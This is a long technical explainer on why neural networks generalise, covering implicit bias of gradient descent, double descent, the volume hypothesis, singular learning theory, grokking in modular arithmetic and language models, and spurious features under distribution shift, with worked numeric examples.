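The theorem doesn't conflict with this, because counting every labelling equally amounts to drawing the labels at random. It correctly predicts the random-label results in the table above, where every network performs at chance. The labels people collect for real tasks are far from random. The 50,000 true labels of CIFAR-10 take 20.3 kilobytes to store directly, but the supplement to *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* reports a network that, together with the corrections for its mistakes, encodes them in 8.6 kilobytes. The chance that random labels could be compressed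 this much is less than one in 2 to the power of 95,000, so labellings with that much structure barely affect an average over all labellings.

The theorem does rule out making predictions from the fit alone. A learner has to prefer some of the functions that match the training labels to others, and that preference has to suit the task. This applies to description lengths too. The bound containing K is valid for any code chosen in advance, but it is vacuous if the code gives long descriptions to every function that fits.

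## What selects one function among the many that fit

Gradient descent itself affects which fitting function is selected, even without an added penalty. Take a linear model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a single training example with input (1, 2) and label 5. The weights (1, 2), (5, 0) and (−1, 3) all fit it exactly, but for the new input (2, 1) they predict 4, 10 and 1. Training error cannot distinguish these three settings, but gradient descent starting from zero always ends at (1, 2).

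### The nearest fit

For a linear model, the gradient on one example is the error multiplied by the input, so every step adds some multiple of the input (1, 2) to the weights. If the weights start at (0, 0), they always equal c × (1, 2) for some number c. The output is then 5c, which matches the target of 5 when c = 1.

The exact fits form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, which is perpendicular to the direction (1, 2). Gradient descent therefore reaches that line at the point closest to where it started. If it starts from zero, that point is the solution with the smallest norm, or length as a vector. Its norm is √5, compared with √10 for (−1, 3) and 5 for (5, 0).

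If training starts at (4, −2) instead, the output for the training input is again 0, so the steps again add (1, 2) in total and training ends at (5, 0). If it starts at (−2, 1), it ends at (−1, 3). The part of the starting weights perpendicular to the training input never changes, because every step is parallel to that input.

Lafon and Thomas (2021) prove this in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* for independent examples that number fewer than the weights. The result also holds for mini-batches, because each step still adds a combination of training inputs. A network in the fixed-feature regime is linear in the changes to its parameters, so training it with squared loss finds the fit that needs the smallest total change.

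Which function has the smallest norm depends on the units of the inputs. If we record x₂ in units ten times larger, the training input becomes (1, 0.2) and the new input becomes (2, 0.1). Gradient descent from zero then finds weights of about (4.81, 0.96), which give a prediction of 9.7 instead of 4.

The form of the model matters as much. Suppose each weight is a product, w₁ = a₁b₁ and w₂ = a₂b₂, as in the two-layer model ŷ = abx. If both a's start at 0 and both b's at 10, the features barely change and training ends very close to (1, 2). If all four numbers start at 0.01, training ends at about (0.02, 2.49), which predicts 2.5 for the new input. As with the strong and weak correlations in the two-layer model, the product with the larger input grows first, and here it ends up accounting for nearly all of the output. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan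 and colleagues, 2023) analyses models of this kind and shows that the loss, the depth and the scale of the starting weights all affect which fit training finds.

### The widest margin

In classification, no finite weights bring the cross-entropy loss to zero. If a flat boundary can separate the classes, larger weights can always make the correct classes more probable, so the weights keep growing during training while their direction converges. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that this direction gives the maximum-margin boundary, the one whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible.

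An example's effect on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score improves. An example with a score of 5 has about 150 times the effect of one with a score of 10. If the weights double, the scores double too, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary have a meaningful effect, and training moves the boundary until it is as far from the nearest examples as possible.

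This limit doesn't depend on the starting weights, but training approaches it extremely slowly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) gives the distance from the limit after T steps as roughly proportional to 1/log T. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

For deep networks the result is weaker. It covers ReLU networks with no skip connections and no bias terms after the first layer. If the loss gets small enough, their weights converge to a direction that meets the standard necessary conditions for a maximum margin, but that direction may not even be a local maximum. ResNets have skip connections, and Vardi writes that the implicit bias of such networks is not well understood.

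### Simple patterns first

Gradient descent also fits some patterns sooner than others, as it did with the slope and height of the line through the five points. In a linear model, it first fits the patterns that the features express most strongly. In many models, including common neural networks, these patterns vary slowly with the input. Researchers call the resulting preference for smooth functions spectral bias.

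*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) uses Legendre polynomials, a standard set of curves of increasing degree, to illustrate how gradient descent selects one fit among many. Under the usual scaling, the average square of the degree-10 curve is 1/21 that of the constant curve, so its coefficient must be about 4.6 times as large to contribute as much. Gradient descent starting from zero keeps coefficients small, so it fits what it can with low-degree curves and uses high-degree ones for the remainder.

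Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) observed this order directly in networks. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, they gave wrong labels to 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images and tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. The networks learned only the correct labels in the first 100 passes through the data, or 300 for the smallest of the three networks, and fitted the wrong ones later.

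People can also build such a preference in by hand. Wilson fits polynomials with many terms while minimising

loss = misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. With γ = 2, a coefficient on x¹⁵ costs 32,768 times as much as an equally large constant. In his tests on three problems, a 15th-degree polynomial with this kind of penalty predicted as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial, at every size of training set. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, since it makes complicated functions expensive without forbidding them.

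He adds that the model will choose a straight line when the data lie on one. That is only approximately true. With inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, correct labels y = x, and terms up to x⁵, the cheapest exact fit for γ = 2 is

f(x) = x − 0.03(x⁵ − 5x³ + 4x)

Its penalty is 1.76, compared with 2 for the line, because its smaller coefficient of x lowers the penalty by more than the higher terms raise it. It stays close to the line between the data points, but at x = 3 it predicts about −0.6, where the line gives 3. With γ = 10 the model predicts 2.96 there, so the penalty has to be steep before the model extrapolates like a line.

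### Why test error can peak and fall again

As a model gets more parameters, its test error often falls, rises to a peak at about the size where the model can first fit every training label, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. A 2019 paper by Belkin and colleagues made it famous, though Wilson traces it to 1989.

Two training examples are enough to show where the peak comes from. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the correct label is the first number. The training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), so both labels should be 1, but the second is wrongly recorded as 1.1. A linear model with two weights can fit both labels only with the weights (−9, 10), because the second weight has to be 10 to turn an input difference of 0.01 into an output difference of 0.1. For the new input (1, 2), the model predicts 11 instead of 1.

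Suppose we now add a third input, unrelated to the label, that is 1 in the first example and −1 in the second. Of the many exact fits, the one with the smallest norm is about (0.52, 0.53, −0.05). The weight on the third input helps fit the wrong label, and the prediction for the new input is about 1.5 or 1.6, depending on the third value. Adding a parameter irrelevant to the task has made the prediction much better.

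Lafon and Thomas give an exact formula for a larger case. The label is a weighted sum of 100 independent normal inputs plus noise of variance σ². The model sees n examples, uses only p of the inputs, and takes the smallest-norm fit when there are several. Let k be the sum of the squared true weights on the inputs it uses, and m the sum for those it leaves out. The expected squared error is

- (m + σ²)(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) when p ≤ n − 2
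- k(1 − n/p) + (m + σ²)(1 + n/(p − n − 1)) when p ≥ n + 2

and infinite in between. With 40 examples, k + m = 1, σ² = 0.04 and randomly chosen inputs, the formula gives the following averages.

| Inputs used | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 30 | 3.21 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 50 | 3.04 |
| 80 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

The first descent is missing here because a few inputs chosen at random explain too little to offset the error in estimating their weights. If the most important inputs were added first, the error could fall before it rose. The second descent happens because the fit spreads the noise over more weights and the model leaves out fewer relevant inputs.

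The formula also implies that more data can increase the expected error. With 42 inputs, the expected error rises from 1.43 with 20 examples to 25.4 with 40, because the model can barely fit 40 examples.

The same shape appears in deep networks. Lafon and Thomas reproduce measurements by Nakkiran and colleagues, who trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 after making 15% of the labels wrong. The test error had a second descent as the networks got wider and as training went on. It peaked near the point where the training procedure is barely able to fit the training set, not where the number of parameters equals the number of examples. That point depends on the length of training and on weight decay as well as on network size.

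Kubo and colleagues saw the second descent over time only in the largest of their three networks, which had six hidden layers. Its test loss rose while it fitted the wrong labels, then began to fall again after about 7,000 passes. The smaller networks eventually fitted the training labels equally well, but their test loss never had a second descent in as many as a million passes, so fitting the noise is not enough to cause one.

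### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

When some labels are wrong, a model that fits them all exactly must be wrong at those points, and its predictions elsewhere can suffer too. This overfitting is called benign if the expected error still approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows. It is tempered if the error settles at a worse but still useful level, and catastrophic if the error grows without limit or the predictions become no better than guessing.

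Nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest training example, is a case of tempered overfitting. If 10% of training labels are wrong and the classes are otherwise well separated, it misclassifies about 10% of new inputs no matter how much data it has.

In 2020, Bartlett and colleagues found conditions for the benign case in linear regression. Roughly, a few strong features must carry the signal, and far more weak features than there are examples must absorb the noise. Suppose there are 100 examples, one strong feature with variance 1, and 10,000 irrelevant features with variance 0.0001 each. The smallest-norm fit gives the strong feature about 99% of its correct weight, and the weak features fit whatever is left. Each example has a nearly unique pattern across the weak features, so very little of what they fit carries over to a new input. The part that does adds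 an error of about 100/10,000, or 1%, of the noise variance.

With 200 weak features instead, still of variance 0.0001, the added error is about as large as the noise. If the number of weak features stays at twice the number of examples as both grow, overfitting is tempered. With about 100 weak features, the model is at the peak of double descent, which Lavie and colleagues give as the typical case of catastrophic overfitting.

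Wilson uses "benign overfitting" more loosely, for any model that can fit noise and still predict well on structured data. By the stricter definition, the overfitting in the image networks trained on partly random labels looks tempered rather than benign, because their test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. Kubo and colleagues call the falling test loss in their large network benign, but the fall doesn't show that the network meets the stricter definition, because the loss may still have ended well above the best achievable.

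### Optimiser, architecture or volume

The linear results suggest that gradient descent is responsible for good generalisation. One version of this idea credits the random noise from mini-batches. Geiping and colleagues tested it in 2021 by training large ResNets on the full data at every step, and Wilson reports that the networks did nearly as well as with mini-batches. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that this took some explicit regularisation. The noise therefore seems unnecessary, but gradient descent without it is still biased towards the fit nearest its starting point.

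In 2022, Chiang and colleagues dropped gradient descent and instead drew weights at random until a network fit the training set. The resulting networks had test accuracy competitive with ordinary training. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among the settings that fit the training set, those that generalise well take up far more of the space of weights than those that generalise badly. If so, almost any search that finds a fit would find one that generalises well.

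A counting argument makes this plausible. Take a network with ten inputs, 100 hidden units and no biases, in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Suppose ten hidden units are enough to produce the correct labels. Then we need to fix only the 100 weights into those ten units and the 100 output weights, 90 of which are 0. The other 900 weights can have any values, because they feed hidden units whose output weights are 0. Since each of the 200 fixed weights has three possible values, at least one setting in 3²⁰⁰ computes the right function.

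A setting with an expected error above 3% has less than a 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of fitting 10,000 independent examples. This chance is so much smaller than one in 3²⁰⁰ that, on average, such settings make up less than one part in 10³⁶ of all those that fit. If the labels had required particular values for all 1,100 weights, the same calculation would have given no guarantee. This argument is closely related to penalizing a function for the length of its description, except that the architecture determines the code used for the description.

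Buzaglo and colleagues made this argument in 2024 for weights that can take only a limited set of values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend it to continuous weights, where each weight of the small network must be able to vary somewhat without spoiling the output. If a network of width w and depth d can produce the labels, a randomly chosen network of width W and depth D that fits the examples has an error of at most about wdWD/n, apart from logarithmic factors. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about ten million weights.

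If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound for deep enough networks is about Wε. With W = 1,000, the bound is uninformative unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong, so it is of little use for wide networks with realistic label noise.

In matrix factorisation, a model fills in the missing entries of a table. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the volume hypothesis fails for this task when the network is wide compared with its depth, and that gradient descent is then necessary for good generalisation.

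Experimental results also conflict. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) compared random fits with trained ones on samples of at most 32 examples. Making networks wider improved only the trained ones, so they attribute that benefit to the optimiser. Making networks deeper hurt both about equally, which they attribute to the architecture. They also argue that an earlier result by Chiang and colleagues does not hold when the networks are properly initialised and the loss is properly scaled. Yang and colleagues, using larger training sets, estimated that most weight settings with low training loss predict about as well as trained networks or better.

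Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict. Drawing weights at random until they fit hundreds of examples would take far too long, so they used a random walk that steers away from accuracies it has already visited often to estimate how many settings of the weights have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1. The smallest network had the following test accuracies on pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothes (Fashion-MNIST).

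| Training examples | Digits, typical random fit | Digits, gradient descent | Clothes, typical random fit | Clothes, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With more data, the advantage of gradient descent shrinks from 30 points to 13.5 on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothes. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture becomes the larger influence as data accumulate.

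The results only partly support this. On digits, the typical random fit made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by that measure the advantage grew. The ratio also rose for the other two networks on digits, but it fell for all three on clothes. With 600 examples, gradient descent was still ahead by 5 to 14 points in every case. For networks and training sets of this size, then, stochastic gradient descent does not behave like uniform sampling from the fits, although *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) calls it increasingly evident that it does.

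Pakman and colleagues also object to volume as a basic explanation. Whether a setting generalises well depends on the true labels of new inputs, so the claim that good settings take up most of the space partly restates what it should explain. They prefer the explanation that the architecture makes simple functions common among random weights, which researchers can check without choosing a task. They cite a 2025 finding by Mingard and colleagues that moving networks into a chaotic regime weakens this bias towards simple functions and harms generalisation.

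### Singular learning theory

The model ŷ = abx shows how volume can favour a simple function even with continuous weights. If a and b each range from −2 to 2, the settings whose slope ab is within 0.001 of 1 cover an area of about 0.0055. The settings whose slope is within 0.001 of 0, where the output does not depend on the input, cover about 0.037, nearly seven times as much. With a tolerance of one millionth, the ratio is nearly twelve.

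The settings that give a slope of exactly 1 form two smooth curves, while those that give exactly 0 form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. Mathematicians call such a crossing a singularity. Near it, both weights are small and can vary a lot without changing the product much, so the region of good settings is wider there.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how these points affect learning. As the tolerance ε on the loss shrinks, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. In a model where many settings compute the same function, λ can be much smaller, so it measures how many parameters are effectively in use. For both slopes above, λ is ½ instead of 1, and the crossing adds a logarithmic factor to the volume.

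A Bayesian learner, which weighs all settings by how well they explain the data, favours regions where the following quantity is low:

n × (average loss) + λ log n

With 10,000 examples, a λ that is lower by 10 in one region than in another offsets a loss that is higher by about 0.009 per example. As the number of examples n grows, the loss counts for more and the learner moves to regions that fit better, sometimes abruptly.

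*Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an essay introducing the theory, argues that this is why large networks generalise. The biggest doubt it raises is whether Bayesian inference has much to do with stochastic gradient descent, which follows one path instead of weighing all settings. The theory as presented there also assumes that some setting matches the truth exactly, and λ is very hard to compute for realistic networks.

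*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reports smaller estimated volumes around trained networks that had overfitted than around those that generalised. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, but the paper doesn't claim to confirm any specific version of it.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) examines why training on a small data set never finds the better solutions found with a large one, even though those solutions also fit the small set. The volume hypothesis implies that other solutions take up more of the parameter space when there are few examples. The largest region of solutions is therefore not always the best, and adding data changes which region is largest.

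### When the simpler function is the wrong one

These mechanisms help only if the desired function is simple in the sense the learner is biased toward. Gerbelot and colleagues give the general guarantee for a learner that balances fit against complexity. The learner's expected error is at most that of any chosen good predictor, plus a term that grows with the capacity of the family of functions no more complex than that predictor. If every good predictor is complex, this family has very large capacity, so the guarantee is weak.

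Suppose the true weights in the opening example are (5, 0). Gradient descent from zero still finds (1, 2) and predicts 4 for the new input, but the correct output is 10. More examples with the same input or longer training won't fix this. Preferring the simplest function doesn't settle the choice either, because "simple" can mean different things. The weights (1, 2) have the smallest norm, but (5, 0) uses only one of the two inputs.

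The same problem arises for an animal classifier if the cows in its training photographs all stand on grass and no other animals do. "Green background" and "shape of a cow" then fit the labels equally well, and a preference for simple functions favours the background if it is easier to compute.

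## A network that memorises first and generalises later

A network can also change which function it computes long after it has fitted every training label. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) report this in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the kind of network most language models use, to fill in tables of arithmetic.

One table was for division modulo 97. The answer to x/y is the number z from 0 to 96 for which zy and x leave the same remainder when divided by 97. Each number has its own arbitrary symbol, like the people in the family-tree task, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. The table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them.

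Training accuracy became nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking. Anyone who stopped training at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. In a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. On some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the entries.

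### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network computes once it generalises. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted the training pairs quickly and generalised after about 10,000 steps.

The method they found places the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle, with a at the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers go round. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn makes no difference, just as adding p makes no difference to a remainder. The network carries this out in three steps:

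1. The first layer turns a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for b.
2. The middle layers combine these through the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B, which gives the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/p.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This is a weighted sum of the two values from step 2, with weights cos(2πkc/p) and sin(2πkc/p).

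With p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 6, the cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434 for a, and 0.623 and −0.782 for b. The identities give −0.223 and 0.975 for a + b, which are the coordinates of 2 on the circle. The scores are as follows.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The highest score is at c = 2, which is right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 9 leaves a remainder of 2.

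With p = 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong answers, which score 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each frequency gives its highest score to the right answer, but their scores for the wrong answers differ. If the five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

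### How good the evidence is

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the weights were periodic. When they split the first layer's weights into waves of different frequencies, only six were substantial, and later layers made significant use of five. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 responded mostly to a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs.

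A close fit of this kind could still be a coincidence, so they also intervened on the network and found that it depends on these waves and on very little else. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions of hidden activity that carry the five cosines and five sines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

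The same interventions can track the circuit (the part of the network that carries out the method) while it forms. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the outputs. The *excluded loss* is the training loss when those five are removed. If the network has memorised its examples, removing a few frequencies should raise the loss only slightly, so a rising excluded loss means the network is coming to rely on the circuit.

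The network memorised the training examples during the first 1,400 steps. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The test loss dropped only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as the sum of the squared weights fell sharply. Most of the circuit had formed before this last phase, which mainly removed the memorised answers that interfered with it.

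These measures can't yet serve as an early warning. Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to watch because they had already analysed the finished network, and they write that they have no way to predict when the drop will come. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely in grokking, but notes that the measures typically depend on analysing the network at the end of training.

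*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) goes further and argues that training sharpens an algorithm the network already contains. The researchers took networks that had failed to generalise because of wrong labels, measured the positions of the waves in them, and used those positions to build idealised networks. The idealised networks reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the originals. Some of that accuracy must come from the idealisation, because the researchers supplied perfect waves and took only their positions from the original networks.

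### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Different networks can add modulo p in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues called the method described above the "clock" and described a second one, the "pizza". According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), a clock has to multiply the values for a and b together to add their angles, whereas a pizza adds the two points on the circle as vectors.

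The sum of two such vectors points halfway between them, and it gets shorter the further apart they are. The pizza's scores are therefore the clock's scores multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. In the example with 3 and 6, that factor is 0.22 for k = 1, so the right answer still scores highest, but by a much smaller margin. For k = 2 the factor is 0.90. Using several frequencies can therefore compensate for the pairs that any one of them handles badly.

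The clock and pizza methods use the same waves, so removing frequencies damages both and can't show which one a network uses. Fitting the clock's formula isn't conclusive either, since *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the formula explains 81% of the variation in the scores of an artificial pure pizza. Nanda and colleagues' 95% is evidence for a clock, but weaker evidence than it would be if the formula explained almost none of the variation in a pizza's scores.

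A better test uses the difference a − b, which affects the right answer's score in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Researchers hold the difference fixed and measure what fraction of the variation in that score remains. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that Zhong and colleagues found 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. Its own networks were all above 0.97.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one method based on remainders. With p = 59 and a frequency of 15, a hidden unit's activity peaks every 3.93 numbers, so a unit that is strongly active at *a* is also strongly active at *a* + 4 and *a* − 4. Its activity gives a rough remainder on division by four. Several rough remainders together can identify a number, much as exact remainders on division by 5 and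 7 identify any number from 0 to 34. This account is compatible with the trigonometric one because it describes the same waves more abstractly.

None of these papers explains why training finds waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the existence of a wave-based solution doesn't mean gradient descent must find it, and treats that as a separate question. The reason isn't specific to transformers, since *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a small set of frequencies in networks that read their inputs one at a time.

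### The cheaper circuit

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that a network abandons a memorising solution that already fits because a generalising one can produce the same scores with smaller weights. With cross-entropy, training keeps pushing up the scores of the correct answers even at 100% accuracy, while weight decay shrinks the weights. If one circuit produces a given score with smaller weights, relying more on that circuit lowers the total loss. On this account, grokking requires a generalising circuit that is more efficient in this sense than the memorising one but slower to learn.

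A circuit that memorises has to store every new example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. A circuit that adds correctly already handles new examples, so its weights don't need to change. Below some critical number of examples, the memorising circuit should therefore need smaller weights than the one that adds.

Varma and colleagues tested the claim about weight size directly on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. As the data grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, while networks that relied on the trigonometric circuit did not.

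They also predicted two effects that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported. One is *ungrokking*, in which a network that has grokked goes back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. They trained networks on the full table and then on small subsets of it, and test accuracy fell from near 100% to near zero when the subset was below a certain size. This threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory requires, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits together.

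The other effect is *semi-grokking*, a late rise to middling test accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. At least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples showed it clearly, which is rather thin support. Varma and colleagues say their theory allows for semi-grokking but doesn't strictly imply it.

The biggest problem for this account is that it relies on weight decay, but grokking can occur without it. The run on division modulo 97, with its delay of almost a million steps, used none. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, failed to grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that gradient descent itself has a mild bias towards efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay.

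### Learning the features late

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) explain the delay in generalisation without relying on weight decay. They argue that the network first fits the labels while its features stay nearly fixed, and generalises only once those features have begun to change.

Grokking occurred in a two-layer network trained to add modulo 23 on 90% of the pairs, with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The overall size of the weights grew during training, so an explanation that requires the weights to shrink cannot account for grokking in general.

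Their theory predicts a delay when the starting features suit the task badly, the features change slowly, and the amount of data is in a middle range. They studied a task with D inputs whose label is half the square of one weighted sum of them. As with the parity of two inputs, a network needs roughly D² examples with fixed features and roughly D with learned features. Between those two amounts, the network can fit the training set early and still has enough information to find the right features later.

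They tested the idea by varying the multiplier on the output, which also separates the two training regimes. A larger multiplier lengthened the delay, and a small enough one removed it. Grokking also nearly disappeared in Nanda and colleagues' transformer at a multiplier of 0.15.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on image, language and molecular tasks in *Omnigrok*, using unusually large starting weights for handwritten digits. Kumar and colleagues also removed the delay on the digits by changing only the multiplier, keeping the starting weights as large as before. Large weights therefore seem to matter mostly because they keep the features fixed for longer. *Position* (2025) describes grokking as a special case of poor initialisation.

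Feature learning doesn't explain every case of grokking either. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, models with no hidden layers whose features could change. Delayed generalisation alone therefore does not prove that a network has reorganised its representation. In the modular-addition networks, the evidence for reorganisation comes from the weights and the interventions.

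The two accounts of grokking mostly explain different things. Circuit efficiency explains which solution is stable in the end. It also predicted ungrokking, which the change of regime gives no obvious reason to expect in a network that already has the right features. The change of regime explains why the better solution comes late, which Varma and colleagues list as an open puzzle. Both accounts predict that the amount of data matters.

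### How long the delay lasts

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, connect the two accounts. With squared loss, weight decay stops a network from matching its labels exactly, even when every answer is correct. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases and with a fixed kernel, the fraction of a pattern left unfitted is

2λ/(Λ + 2λ)

where λ is the weight decay (suitably scaled) and Λ measures how strongly the current features express the pattern. With λ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 1 is missing only 2%, but one of strength 0.02 is missing half. Training keeps working on that remainder, and under conditions that Pracher and colleagues partly assume, this strengthens the very features that were too weak.

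The theory implies that the delay is roughly proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay). Pracher and colleagues confirmed this over thousands of combinations of the two settings, and *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) separately measured nearly the same dependence. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) gives figures for addition modulo 97 at a fixed learning rate, with ten runs per setting.

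| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

When weight decay rises from 0.1 to 1, the time falls by a factor of six, not ten, so the rule is only approximate here. Above 1, weight decay hinders learning. Under the rule, runs at 0.01 would need about 127,000 steps, so they may have ended too early.

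The timing is weaker support for feature learning than it looks. Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models with weight decay follow the same rule, although their features never change. Their theory also requires weight decay, so it doesn't cover models trained without it. According to *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), weight decay can change the delay or determine whether a model reaches a given test accuracy, but it isn't necessary for late generalisation.

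### Whether it happens in language models

With enough data the delay disappears. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured how long networks of many sizes took to memorise and to generalise. In modular addition, the table of examples grows with the modulus p, and the fitted trends predict that beyond p ≈ 168 no network of any size would grok consistently. The trends come from primes up to 139, so this is a modest extrapolation. Language models train on enormous amounts of text, mostly in a single pass, so a long gap between fitting and generalising is unlikely in them.

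Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in ten saved versions of OLMoE, a language model with seven billion parameters. They did not find that the model memorised most of its data first and improved on most tests later. They did report "local" grokking, in which the loss on a group of training texts levelled off well before the model began to answer a matched group of test questions correctly.

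The sharp jumps in that result warrant some caution because Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by when the model started to answer them consistently, which almost guarantees a jump at that point for each group. They also counted a text as memorised when its loss became low and stayed low, which can happen before the model has trained on it. OLMoE sends each input through a selection of smaller networks called experts, and the more interesting finding is that the routes for different texts became more alike after the loss had settled.

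In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". They separated the pairs whose key phrase had appeared in the training text from those whose key phrase had not. For five kinds of grammatical rule, the model improved on the unseen phrases later than on the seen ones.

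Both studies differ from the arithmetic experiments because a language model in pre-training keeps receiving new text, and some of its late improvement may come from that text. Power and colleagues' network had the same 4,656 examples throughout, so its late improvement could only come from further training on examples it already fitted.

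## New inputs from different conditions, and features that stop working

Nearly all the test accuracies so far come from inputs with the same source as the training data, like the held-out half of a division table. In use, a model also receives photographs from another camera, records of patients at another hospital or text from a later year. A good score on the original test set does not guarantee good accuracy after such a distribution shift.

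The problem with cows on grass also arises with less extreme numbers. Suppose half the photographs show a cow and half show a camel, each on grass or sand. In 95% of the training images, cows are on grass and camels are on sand. The animal is sometimes small or half hidden, so judging by the animal gives the right label in only 90% of images, whatever the background. A rule that uses only the background is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the animal, both in training and on a test set from the same source. On new photographs where each animal appears equally often on each background, the background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, while the animal rule's stays at 90%.

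Using both cues doesn't help. They conflict in 14% of training images, and the background is right in 68% of those (0.095 out of 0.14), so the most accurate combined rule follows the background every time. More training images of the same kind would lead to the same rule, and a preference for simple functions can make the problem worse.

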